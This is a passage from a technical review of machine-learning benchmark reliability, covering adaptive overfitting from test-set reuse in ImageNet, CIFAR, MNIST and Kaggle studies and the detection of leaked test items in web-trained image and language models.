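Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the workers' judgements. With about ten workers per image, an unclear image will sometimes get a high selection frequency by chance. Unclear images are common in raw Flickr search results but rarer in ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered them out. A new image is therefore less clear, on average, than an old one with the same measured frequency, so matching the measured frequencies let unclear images into the new test set.

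Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. When they repeated the matching on the earlier data with only five judgements per image, which makes the measurements noisier, the accuracy gap widened from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

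Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. They attributed about 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop to the mismatch, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points, but they had reason to think both corrected too little. The remainder could reflect other differences between the images or adaptive overfitting, and their method can't separate the two.

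The CIFAR-10 drop has no such explanation. Recht and colleagues suspected small variations in how people chose the images, but several checks failed to find a difference:

- They trained networks to tell original test images from new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.
- They added half of the new images to a model's training data, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 84.9% to no more than 85.4%.
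- They asked nine graduate students to label the images that models found hardest, and the students did about as well on the new ones as on the old.

The new images were evidently harder for the models, but these experiments do not reveal what made them so.

### A drop shared by every model

Recht and colleagues point out that their results do not rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Reusing the test set might have inflated all the scores by roughly the same amount. Every model would then lose those points on a fresh test set, but the ranking would stay the same and the slope would look normal, because it depends only on differences between models. They say that detecting this would probably take a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

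Recht and colleagues ran an experiment that helps assess whether reuse inflated the original test scores, although it can't settle the question. They moved the original CIFAR-10 test images into the training data and tested retrained models on images taken out of the training set. Developers had not been selecting models by their scores on these images, so if reuse had inflated the test scores by several points, the retrained models should have scored several points lower. But three different models scored within about a point of their original accuracy on all five groups of images the researchers tried. The ImageNet version of the experiment gave a similar result. The researchers add that the training images may not be a neutral comparison, since developers also choose settings that work well on the training data.

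The CIFAR-10 replication also found a small amount of contamination. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images had near-copies in the training set, and most models classified 99% to 100% of these test images correctly. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the 8% of images with near-copies, its accuracy on the other images is $(0.93 - 0.08)/0.92$, or about 92.4%. The near-copies therefore raised its score by only 0.6 points, while models at this level dropped by eight or nine points on the new test set.

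MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, provides something close to the ideal test. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the archive of handwriting samples used to build MNIST. No developer could have tuned a model on these images, and they came from the same preparation process as the official ones.

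A small network with a 1990s design misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The difference is a little more than chance would usually produce. Reuse may not have caused it, because only 48 people wrote nearly half of the official test digits, and their writing was unusually clean. Even if reuse explains the whole difference, 25 years of experiments on one test set inflated this score by only about a quarter of a point, although the error rate on the recovered digits was about a third higher. For all but one of the methods that Yadav and Bottou tried, the settings that worked best on the official digits also worked best on the recovered ones. For the remaining method, the competing settings did not differ significantly on the official test set.

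In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári tested for overfitting to the ImageNet test set without collecting new images. They shifted each correctly classified image by up to five pixels to find a shift that made the model fail. They then weighted the resulting errors so that, if the model was independent of the images, the average would estimate the same error rate as the ordinary score. A large disagreement would suggest that the model had been fitted to those images. They found no evidence of overfitting to the test set in two well-known networks. However, the method detected overfitting to the training data only when they used far more images than the test set contains, so it may be too weak to detect overfitting to the test set.

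### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competition rules remove the main difficulty that Recht and colleagues faced. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part, and uses the private part for the final ranking. Participants submit predictions for every item without being given the answers or told which part each item belongs to. Kaggle scores both parts but shows only the public score until the competition ends.

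In the three-part formula, the public items are $S$ and the private items are $S'$. Both sets come from the same source, so the distribution gap is zero, and the difference between a submission's public and private accuracy comes only from adaptive overfitting and chance. This comparison can also reveal inflation that affects all submissions equally, which the slope can't.

Roelofs and colleagues selected the 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. These covered many kinds of data, and participants used a wide range of methods, whereas nearly all of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models were convolutional networks, one family of image models. The researchers focused on the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, which they analysed at three levels.

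The Kaggle study first plotted the public accuracy of every submission against its private accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line stayed close to the diagonal on which the two scores are equal. If participants had mostly been overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

The top 10% of submissions by public score had probably adapted most to the public items. Among these submissions, public and private scores still agreed closely in two of the four largest competitions. The public scores were about one point too high in a contest on predicting insurance purchases, and too low by a similar amount in one on speech recognition, which is the opposite of what overfitting would cause.

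In their most sensitive test, Roelofs and colleagues kept each submission's total number of mistakes fixed and imagined dividing the test items at random into the public and private parts. They calculated the probability of a gap between public and private accuracy at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the large competitions had too many small values. The excess was largest among the top submissions, smaller among all submissions together, and smallest among each team's first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, so some probably occurred.

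But the statistical test can detect effects too small to matter. The insurance contest had nearly 200,000 test items, enough to make a gap of half a point statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that each submission had its own random division of the items, when all of them shared one. Many participants use the same software and make similar mistakes, so one chance imbalance between the two parts can produce large gaps for hundreds of submissions at once.

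The largest competition, on predicting voting outcomes, received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public test items. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack described earlier would gain about 12 points on a yes-or-no test of this size. Yet public and private accuracy stayed close, even among the top 10% of submissions. Across the competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues describe the possible overfitting among the best submissions as typically less than one point.

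### Five exceptions and a minimum size

Averaged over all submissions in a competition, the gap between public and private accuracy mostly fell between −2 and +2 points, and positive gaps were about as common as negative ones. Five competitions had larger positive gaps:

- In a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not divided the data in a properly random way, as they confirmed to the researchers.
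- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people, so the items were far from independent.
- One contest had only 90 public test items.
- Two others had only 209 and 100 private test items.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of these as examples of adaptive overfitting. They are clearly right about the robot contest, because its two parts came from different distributions. The case is less clear for the 90-item public set, because theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, and the researchers note that participants can more easily work out which items are public when there are few of them. But chance alone can also produce large gaps at this size. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the score on 90 items has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Averaging over many submissions does not remove this error, because every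 submission was scored on the same 90 items. In the contests with 209 and 100 private items, the gap was smaller among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have made it larger.

Based on how the average gap varies with test-set size, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, though they add that a reliable recommendation would need broader study. The suggestion also applies only to ordinary participants, since the test in the earlier example, where random guesses reached a score of 60%, also had 10,000 items.

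The other 86 competitions used different measures of performance, and Kaggle had released only their total scores, without the results for individual items, so the researchers could not calculate error bars. The overall pattern looked similar. Most public and private scores agreed closely, and the few exceptions often had a known cause, such as a test set that changed between two stages of the contest.

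The Kaggle results can't replace the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications, because a Kaggle public test set is used for only one contest, while a whole field reused the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for about a decade. Only Recht and colleagues tested the effect of that longer reuse, but they had to use new images of uncertain difficulty. They recommend that the makers of future benchmarks hide a second test set from the original collection for several years, so that researchers can later measure adaptive overfitting on data from the same distribution.

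## Why the 2019 results concern reuse and not leaked items

The claims in the 2019 studies are narrower than people often say. Roelofs and colleagues point out that "overfitting" can mean almost any disappointing drop in performance. They did not look for leaked test items, and they limit their conclusions to overfitting caused by test-set reuse because other kinds would require different experiments.

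The 2019 results give little reassurance about leaks. None of the explanations that researchers have offered for the small inflation would also protect a score when the test items are in the training data. The studies were also unlikely to find memorized test items. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications could have detected memorization, but most of their models had little chance to memorize test items. The Kaggle comparison could not have detected it at all.

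### Researchers who notice only improvements

Blum and Hardt suggested that analysts behave roughly like their Ladder algorithm, acting on a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Recht and colleagues list this as one of two mechanisms that may have protected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mania and colleagues mention a related result by Zrnic and Hardt, which gives better guarantees for analysts who can make only limited use of old scores. In both cases, people make limited use of the scores, so little information about the test set reaches the next model.

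A model that trains on leaked test answers can learn them before anyone has scored it, so it makes no difference how cautiously researchers respond to scores afterwards.

### A narrow range of models

Recht and colleagues' other proposed mechanism is that researchers test only a small selection of the possible models. A neural network has an enormous number of possible parameter settings, but researchers score only those that training produces. Most researchers use similar training algorithms on the same training set, and they discard any configuration that fits it poorly. This may produce so few different models that all of them score close to their population accuracy, by the same argument that applies to models fixed in advance.

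The argument works only if the training set is separate from the test set. If the fixed training set contains the test items, researchers still discard the models that fit their training data poorly, so the models they keep have fitted the test items. The range of models is as narrow as before, but every model in it has an inflated score.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both classified it correctly or both got it wrong. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the average pair would have agreed on 62% of the images, but it actually agreed on 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

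This similarity limits the damage from testing many models. If one model's score is close to its population accuracy, a similar model's score can be far off only if it was very lucky on the few images where the two differ. For two equally accurate models that agree on 85% of 50,000 images, chance typically separates their scores by about 0.17 points, compared with 0.28 points if they agreed on only 62%. Testing many similar models therefore carries about as much risk as testing fewer, more varied ones.

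Mania and colleagues calculate that, with the similarity they observed, developers could safely score about four times the 257,397 models in the earlier calculation. The number rises to about 100 million under a stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest. This assumption isn't exactly true of real models, but Mania and colleagues think the departures probably make reuse even safer.

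Models also make similar mistakes when the choice of models depends on earlier scores. Mania and colleagues ran an automated search for good CIFAR-10 networks and picked 20 of the candidates at random. The 20 networks had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 97.5% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, pairs would have agreed on about 93.8%.

However, the theorem behind these calculations requires models that are independent of the test set. Memorization violates this condition and also makes models more similar. In a group of models with a population accuracy of 80% and independent mistakes, any two agree on 68% of items. If they have all memorized the same 30% of the test, any two agree on all of those items and on 68% of the rest, or about 78% overall. If similarity were treated as a sign of safety, the contaminated models would therefore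 look safer than the clean ones.

### Many possible answers

Feldman and colleagues attribute ImageNet's long use as a benchmark partly to its 1,000 classes, because score-guided overfitting becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows. They tested this by deliberately trying to inflate an ImageNet score. Their simulated attacker had a model with an accuracy of about 75% and knew the probability the model assigned to each class for each image. The best attack considered only the few classes with the highest probabilities, and it gained only about three points from 5,000 scores. On a yes-or-no test with the same number of items, the majority-vote attack described earlier would gain about ten points from as many scores. Feldman and colleagues add that attacking a test with many classes takes enough sophistication that a researcher is unlikely to do it by accident.

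The attacker struggles because a score does not reveal which of the 1,000 classes is correct for any given image. A leaked answer does. Consider a model that can only guess, on a test with $m$ equally likely answers per item. If it memorizes a share $s$ of the items, its score rises from $1/m$ to $s + (1-s)/m$, so the inflation is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

If 30% of the test items leak, a model that otherwise guesses at random gains 15 points on a yes-or-no test and almost 30 points on a test with 1,000 classes. Having many classes protects a test against inflation from reuse, but it also means that a leak raises a weak model's score more.

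### What the fresh test sets could have found

A fresh test set is good for detecting memorization. A model cannot have memorized the answers to items that were unpublished when it was trained, so any advantage it gained from memorizing the original items disappears on the new ones. In Recht and colleagues' three-part formula, this loss is part of the adaptivity gap, which covers every way a model can depend on the original test set. If only half of their models had trained on the original test images, that half would have lost noticeably more accuracy than the rest.

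Most models in the 2019 study had learned from the official training set, which the benchmark's creators had kept separate from the test images. These models showed little memorization of test items because their training data contained hardly any. A model trained on billions of web pages may have seen many of them, and we can't infer from the 2019 results how that would affect its score.

The new test sets are also fresh only for models built before their release. Recht and colleagues published both sets with labels, and the new ImageNet photographs had been on Flickr for years before that. A recent web crawl used as training data could include the photographs, the labels or both. Anyone repeating the comparison with current models would have to collect new items.

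### A leak that Kaggle's split would hide

Comparing public and private scores, as the Kaggle study did, would miss memorization even if it affected every submission. Suppose a model has a population accuracy of 80% and has memorized a random 30% of all the test items, public and private alike. On either part, it gets the memorized 30% right and answers 80% of the remaining items correctly:

$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.86.$$

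If the whole collection leaked, a model that would score 80% on new items might score about 86% on both the public and private parts. The expected gap between the two parts is zero, which the study would count as no overfitting. A gap is expected only when a model depends more on the public items than on the private ones. Choosing models by their public scores creates that dependence, but a leak of the whole collection does not.

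Leaked answers were probably rare in the actual competitions because Kaggle released the test items without them. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have fitted their models to the private items without knowing the answers, but they assume this had little effect. Benchmarks that draw on public web pages are more exposed to leakage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, searched the model's training data for benchmark text. It found similar levels of contamination in test sets and in validation sets, which developers use for tuning, even though some of the test sets had no published labels.

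The same problem limits the hidden second test set that Recht and colleagues recommend. Comparing scores on the two sets would reveal a leak of the published file, since the hidden items were never in it. But if the benchmark's creators took their questions from websites, a crawler can collect the source pages for the hidden questions as easily as those for the published ones, which would inflate both scores.

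### Why a larger test does not help

The example generalises easily. If a model has memorized a share $s$ of the test and has accuracy $p$ on the other items, then

$$\text{inflation} = s + (1-s)p - p = s(1-p).$$

Memorized items add to the inflation only if the model would otherwise have got them wrong. In the example, the model memorized 30% of the test and would have got 20% of those items wrong, which is 6% of the test. The formula does not include the number of test items. The table compares this inflation with the effect of picking the best of 1,000 models that each have a population accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes.

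| Test items | Best of 1,000 equally good models (points) | One model that memorized 30% of the items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

A larger test also makes the contaminated score look more trustworthy. The usual 95% margin of error around 86% is about 2.2 points with 1,000 items and about 0.2 points with 100,000, and neither range includes the true 80%. The 10,000-item minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest therefore does not protect against memorization.

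A larger test does reduce the inflation if the leak covers a fixed number of items. A web page with 300 of the test's questions covers 30% of a 1,000-item test but only 3% of a 10,000-item test, where it would inflate this model's score by 0.6 points. If someone posts the complete benchmark online, the whole test can leak, whatever its size.

### Slopes and rankings for web-trained models

Recht and colleagues treated slopes above 1 as evidence against adaptive overfitting. Now suppose that several web-trained models have all memorized the same share $s$ of the original test, and that a fresh test is exactly as hard. Each model's original score is $s + (1-s)A_D$, where $A_D$ is its population accuracy. Apart from sampling error, its score on the new test is then

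$$A_{S'} = \frac{A_S - s}{1-s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A shared leak can produce a slope above 1. If 30% of the original test has leaked, models with population accuracies of 60% and 80% score 72% and 86% on it. The better model leads by 14 points on the original test and by 20 points on the new one, so the slope is about 1.43. The original test ranks the models correctly, but it overstates the weaker model's accuracy by 12 points and the better model's by 6.

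The CIFAR-10 scores would fit such a leak fairly well. A slope of 1.69 corresponds to a shared leak of about 41%. For the three models in the earlier table, the formula predicts new accuracies of 97.3%, 89.0% and 71.8%, which are two to four points above the real ones. We can reject this explanation because the CIFAR-10 training set is public and researchers have searched it for copies of the test images. Outsiders cannot make that check for most language models.

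Web-trained models are also unlikely to share exactly the same leak, since developers use different crawls and filters. Even within one collection of text, overlap varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compared 44,000 benchmark questions with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text. It found little overlap with four of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Winogrande, but very close matches for some questions from MMLU, ARC-Easy and especially BoolQ. Most of the 44,000 questions had no significant match, and a close match does not always give away the answer.

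Leaks can change a ranking when some models have memorized more of the test than others. Suppose model A has a population accuracy of 80% and has memorized nothing, while model B has a population accuracy of 75% and has memorized 30% of the test. Model B scores 82.5% and ranks above model A, although it would score five points lower on new items. Model B would outscore model A by memorizing just over 20% of the test. If the population accuracies were 90% and 89%, the weaker model would need to memorize just over 9%.

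Leaks may also grow over time, because newer models can train on later crawls that contain more copies of an old benchmark. Suppose an older model with a population accuracy of 70% has memorized nothing, and a newer one with 75% has memorized a fifth of the test. They score 70% and 80% on the original test, so a real gain of five points looks like ten, and the slope is 0.5. Growing adaptive overfitting could produce the same slope, so a slope below 1 would show that inflation had grown but not which of the two caused it.

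### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

The 2019 replications involved some leaked items, since the CIFAR-10 training set contained near-copies of some test images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, studied this problem in more detail in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. They used a small network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

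Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, mostly in the training set but occasionally elsewhere in the test set. Most were versions of the same photograph with different colours or cropping. The CIFAR-10 figure is less than half of the 8% that Recht and colleagues found, probably because the two groups differed on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates.

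Networks did much better on test images that had duplicates in the training set. ResNet-110 made no errors on these images in CIFAR-10, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. Barz and Denzler then replaced every duplicated test image with a new one from Tiny Images, the source of both datasets, and scored six networks again. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

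These increases probably overstate the effect of memorization, because the replacement images seem to have been harder. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, deleting the test images that have duplicates in the training set would raise the error rate by about 0.15 points, but replacing them raised it by 0.51. This implies an error rate of roughly 16% on the 325 replacement images. The ResNet-110 that Recht and colleagues tested had a similar error rate of 14.8% on their new CIFAR-10 images, which also came from Tiny Images. Both groups seem to have independently chosen harder images from this collection while trying to match the original test set. On CIFAR-100, deleting the duplicated test images would account for about 2.3 of the 3.2 points that ResNet-110 lost.

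The ranking of the six networks barely changed on the corrected tests, with two networks swapping places on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. A shared leak should produce this result, because all six had trained on the same images and so had access to the same duplicates. The best CIFAR-100 network led the weakest by 10.8 points on the original test and 12.0 on the corrected one. The ratio of the two leads is 1.11, which matches the slope the formula gives for a shared leak of 10%, although the harder replacement images may have contributed to it.

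A similar correction to Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures, also had a small effect. *Training on test data* (2019) removed the 5.98% of test images that were near-duplicates of training images, and the accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Barz and Denzler worry that the duplicates had another effect, which can't be detected from new scores. All the networks they tested were large enough to memorize the whole training set. A smaller network might generalize just as well but memorize fewer duplicates, and its lower test score might have kept it from being published. The leak would then have influenced which methods were published, and later comparisons would be missing the models that weren't.

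The 2019 models did benefit from memorization on CIFAR test images that had duplicates in the training set. The effect on CIFAR-10 was small because few test images had duplicates and the models would have classified most of those correctly anyway. A language model trained on a large part of a difficult test could gain much more.

### Image models trained on the web

Training on web data does not always cause a large leak, as some image models show. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and accompanying text collected from the internet. It can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's training set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, warns that such data could contain a complete copy of a test set, which would make the test meaningless.

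The CLIP researchers therefore looked for test images in the training data with software that detects duplicates. For each benchmark, they separated the test images with a match from those without one, and compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the unmatched images. If a share $s$ of the images have a match, the difference is

$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = s\,(A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{clean}}).$$

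The median share of matched images was 2.2%, and the average was 3.2%. If a model classifies 75% of the unmatched images correctly, a matched share of 3.2% can add at most 0.8 points to its score, and only if it gets every matched image right. According to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), the analysis found no significant overlap with ImageNet but an overlap of about 5% with CIFAR-100, which did improve CLIP's score.

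The CLIP paper acknowledges that the matched images may be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to memorization, which would make the difference in accuracy misleading. If they are harder, for example, memorization could raise CLIP's accuracy on them and still leave it no higher than on the rest.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the analysis insufficiently rigorous for this reason. It also offers contamination as an explanation for why CLIP copes well with some naturally occurring changes in the test images but not with other kinds of change. OpenAI had not released the full training set, so the study searched a public photo collection that had supplied part of it, and found pictures similar to those in the tests with natural changes. This makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show how much the similar pictures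 raised CLIP's scores.

A more recent audit found even less overlap. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) searched three widely used collections of web images and captions for copies of 25,417 images used to test how well models match images with captions. Automatic matching produced 1,195 candidate pairs, but a manual check confirmed copies of only 15 test images. Removing those 15 images changed the three models' average scores by at most 0.02 points each.

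A copied photograph also reveals less than a copied exam question, because the exam question is more likely to have its answer on the same page. A web page's caption for an ImageNet photograph may never mention the correct class. *Multimodal CLIP Inference* argues that a model is unlikely to see the same image and text together unless someone has put the raw benchmark files online.

The findings on CLIP are therefore evidence against assuming that every web-trained model has badly inflated scores. They came from searching the training data, and the good results of the 2019 replications could not have replaced that search.

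### What changed after ImageNet

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the research on model similarity, describes this change in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and at greater length in his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He argues in the essay that the main scientific product of the ImageNet era was its model rankings, because they held up across datasets while accuracies did not. He cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the important ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

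ImageNot ranks model designs that were all trained on the same data. If that data contained some test items, every design would have trained on them, as with the CIFAR duplicates. A language-model leaderboard ranks finished models whose developers each chose their own training data, so a higher score can reflect a better model or more exposure to the test. Hardt compares this to ranking students who prepared different amounts for an exam. His concern includes any training data that resemble the test task, and leaked items are an extreme case.

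Hardt also gives a reason for less stable rankings that does not involve training data. Unlike ImageNet, which tested one task, popular language-model benchmarks combine many. Results from voting theory show that a combined ranking over very different tasks becomes sensitive to irrelevant changes. Adding weak models, for example, can reorder the best ones, so an unstable leaderboard is not by itself a sign of contamination.

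### What still applies to language models

The 2019 studies remain good evidence about reuse. Developers of language models also compare versions by their scores, and selection can inflate the best score in the same way whether the training data came from a labelled collection or a web crawl. The Kaggle study is especially relevant because its participants used many kinds of data and methods. If a benchmark has many items and the answers never leak, these results are a reason to expect ordinary tuning to inflate scores only modestly.

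How much reuse inflates language models' scores may depend on how well these explanations apply to them. The comparison with the Ladder carries over easily, because researchers in any field can ignore scores that don't set a record. The argument about a narrow range of models is weaker, because developers now vary the training data as well as the design. It is also unclear whether language models share mistakes with one another as often as image classifiers did. MMLU's four options per question provide much less protection than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although a test that requires a written answer may provide more.

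## Finding leaked test items in released language models, 2020 to 2026

The 2019 replications reveal little about leaks in web-trained models, so researchers have had to look for leaked test items directly, and they have found many. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of tasks from a popular programming benchmark, sometimes including the official solution. Measuring how much such leaks raise scores is much harder, because some tests detect leaked text without measuring its effect, and others measure a loss of accuracy on new items without identifying the cause.

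### How test items reach a training corpus

Many leaks start with copies of the benchmark. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, warn that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A developer who deletes the official files from a web crawl may therefore miss these copies. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one that was exposed to it.

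Some benchmarks draw on material that was already public. The tasks in SWE-bench, the programming benchmark that OpenAI audited, are bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and the official solutions are the fixes that programmers wrote at the time. A model trained on recent code from those projects is therefore trained on the corrected code, even if its training data doesn't include SWE-bench's own files.

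Research papers also spread test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a private set of arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test items, but their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, prints 50 of them with answers. OpenAI's audit also reproduces several bug reports and fixes from SWE-bench on a public web page.

A translated test question can get past a filter that searches for English text. Test items can also enter the training data later, during fine-tuning, and even testing a model creates some risk. To score closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their private problems to the models' developers. They believed that developers do not usually train on such queries, but they held back a few problems in case the others leaked.

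*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* roughly estimates how much of MMLU is on the open web. For the study, 513 of the benchmark's questions were entered into a search engine, and the top five results for each were checked. For 13.8% of the questions, the results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. This doesn't show that any model trained on those pages. The paper also estimates how much contamination raised scores, but this figure is calculated by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, not measured directly.

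### The GPT-3 search of 2020

OpenAI tried to delete benchmark text from GPT-3's data before training. A bug left some of the detected overlaps in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* therefore estimates how the remaining overlaps affected the scores.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged a test item if any run of 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the training data. For items shorter than 13 words, the whole item had to match. The paper then compared the model's score on the unflagged items with its score on the full test. The rule was deliberately too broad, so that the unflagged items would almost certainly be clean.

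In a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half the items. Most scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the flagged items, and the changes were no larger on benchmarks with more flagged items. The researchers looked more closely at the exceptions and at the benchmarks with the most overlap.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Score on unflagged items | What the researchers found in the training data |
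|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP (reading comprehension) | Over 90% | Too few items to compare well | The passages, but not the questions and answers |
| Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 45% | 2.6% lower | 132 of the puzzles, in a different format |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 29% | 3 points lower | Some of the web pages that the item writers had used |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 25% | Changed by 1–2 points on a translation scale | Text in one language, without its translation |
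| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | A substantial share | Within 0.5% | Genuine test passages |

The PIQA result shows why these comparisons are hard to interpret. Removing the flagged items, 29% of the total, lowered GPT-3's score by three points, so GPT-3 was about ten points more accurate on those items than on the others. Memorization could explain this, but a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar decrease. The researchers suspected that the items with copied text were easier. They couldn't prove it, so they marked the published PIQA score with an asterisk, and did the same for Winograd. They also withheld GPT-3's results on five language-modelling tests because the training data contained almost all of the test text.

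As in the CLIP analysis, a difference in difficulty could also hide an effect of memorization. The researchers thought this unlikely, because so many benchmarks showed almost no change and small models showed similar changes.

Later searches gave similar results. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced Google's model FLAN, used much the same method on a corpus nearly five times as large. ReCoRD and PIQA stood out because the model scored more than 1% lower on their clean items than it did overall. In both tasks, the model chooses the best continuation of a text, so having seen the complete sentence gives it an advantage. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes an openly published training set, found no clear relationship across its tasks between the amount of overlap and the change in score. On most tasks, including MMLU, its model did about as well on the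 cleaner items as on the full test.

These results suggest that a high overlap count alone is weak evidence of an inflated score. Most matches do not reveal the answer, and a model may retain little of a page that appears once in a huge corpus. A search can also miss real leaks. The 13-word rule misses a copy if at least one word in every run of 13 has changed, and a translation shares almost no wording with the original. Only people with access to the training data can run the search, so outsiders have to trust the result a closed developer reports.

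### Tests for memorized text

A tester who doesn't have the training data can still check whether a model reproduces test items word for word. The tester gives the model the beginning of an item, or only its identifier, and compares the output with the rest of the item. A long exact match is hard to explain unless the text was in the training data. A failure to reproduce the item is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to recite the question.

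A variant for multiple-choice tests hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reproduced the hidden option exactly for 14.2% of the questions on average. That is well above the rate blind guessing would produce, though a reader can infer some wrong options, such as the missing member of a set of true-or-false combinations.

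The study's headline figure, signs of memorization on 72.5% of the questions, is much higher but depends on weaker evidence. It also counts questions where the model's guess shared half its words with the hidden option, or where the model filled in one missing word of the question, which ordinary knowledge of English is often enough to do. The results for DeepSeek-R1 look particularly unreliable. R1 had the highest rate of partial matches but no exact matches, and it answered only 29% of a separate sample of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. A fault in how the study read R1's output would explain this better than an unusual kind of memory.

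Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on, but also to text that is simply predictable, and the two are difficult to tell apart. Oren and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the order of the items. If a benchmark lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. The tester shuffles the questions 99 times and calculates the probability of the published order and of each shuffled one. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of having the highest probability.

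The order test has a known rate of false alarms, which most of the other tests lack, but it can only detect leaks that preserve the benchmark's order. It would miss questions scattered across forum posts, or a file that the developer shuffled before training. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) make the same criticism of several tests that require the benchmark's name or order to have leaked along with its items.

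*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confidence in a test item with and without another item from the same benchmark placed before it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually raises its confidence by showing what the questions look like. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the extra item adds nothing and may disrupt its recall. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

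Zawalski and colleagues tried this on 13 models with public training data. In 99.9% of comparisons, a dataset from the training data scored higher than one the model had not been trained on. The figure for a test based on plain probabilities was 75.7%. But the training datasets included large sections of the corpus, so this result does not show that the test can detect a single quiz page. The score also rises when a model trains on similar material. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score indicated high contamination even on MMLU questions it had not been trained on. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say that a high score doesn't prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data.

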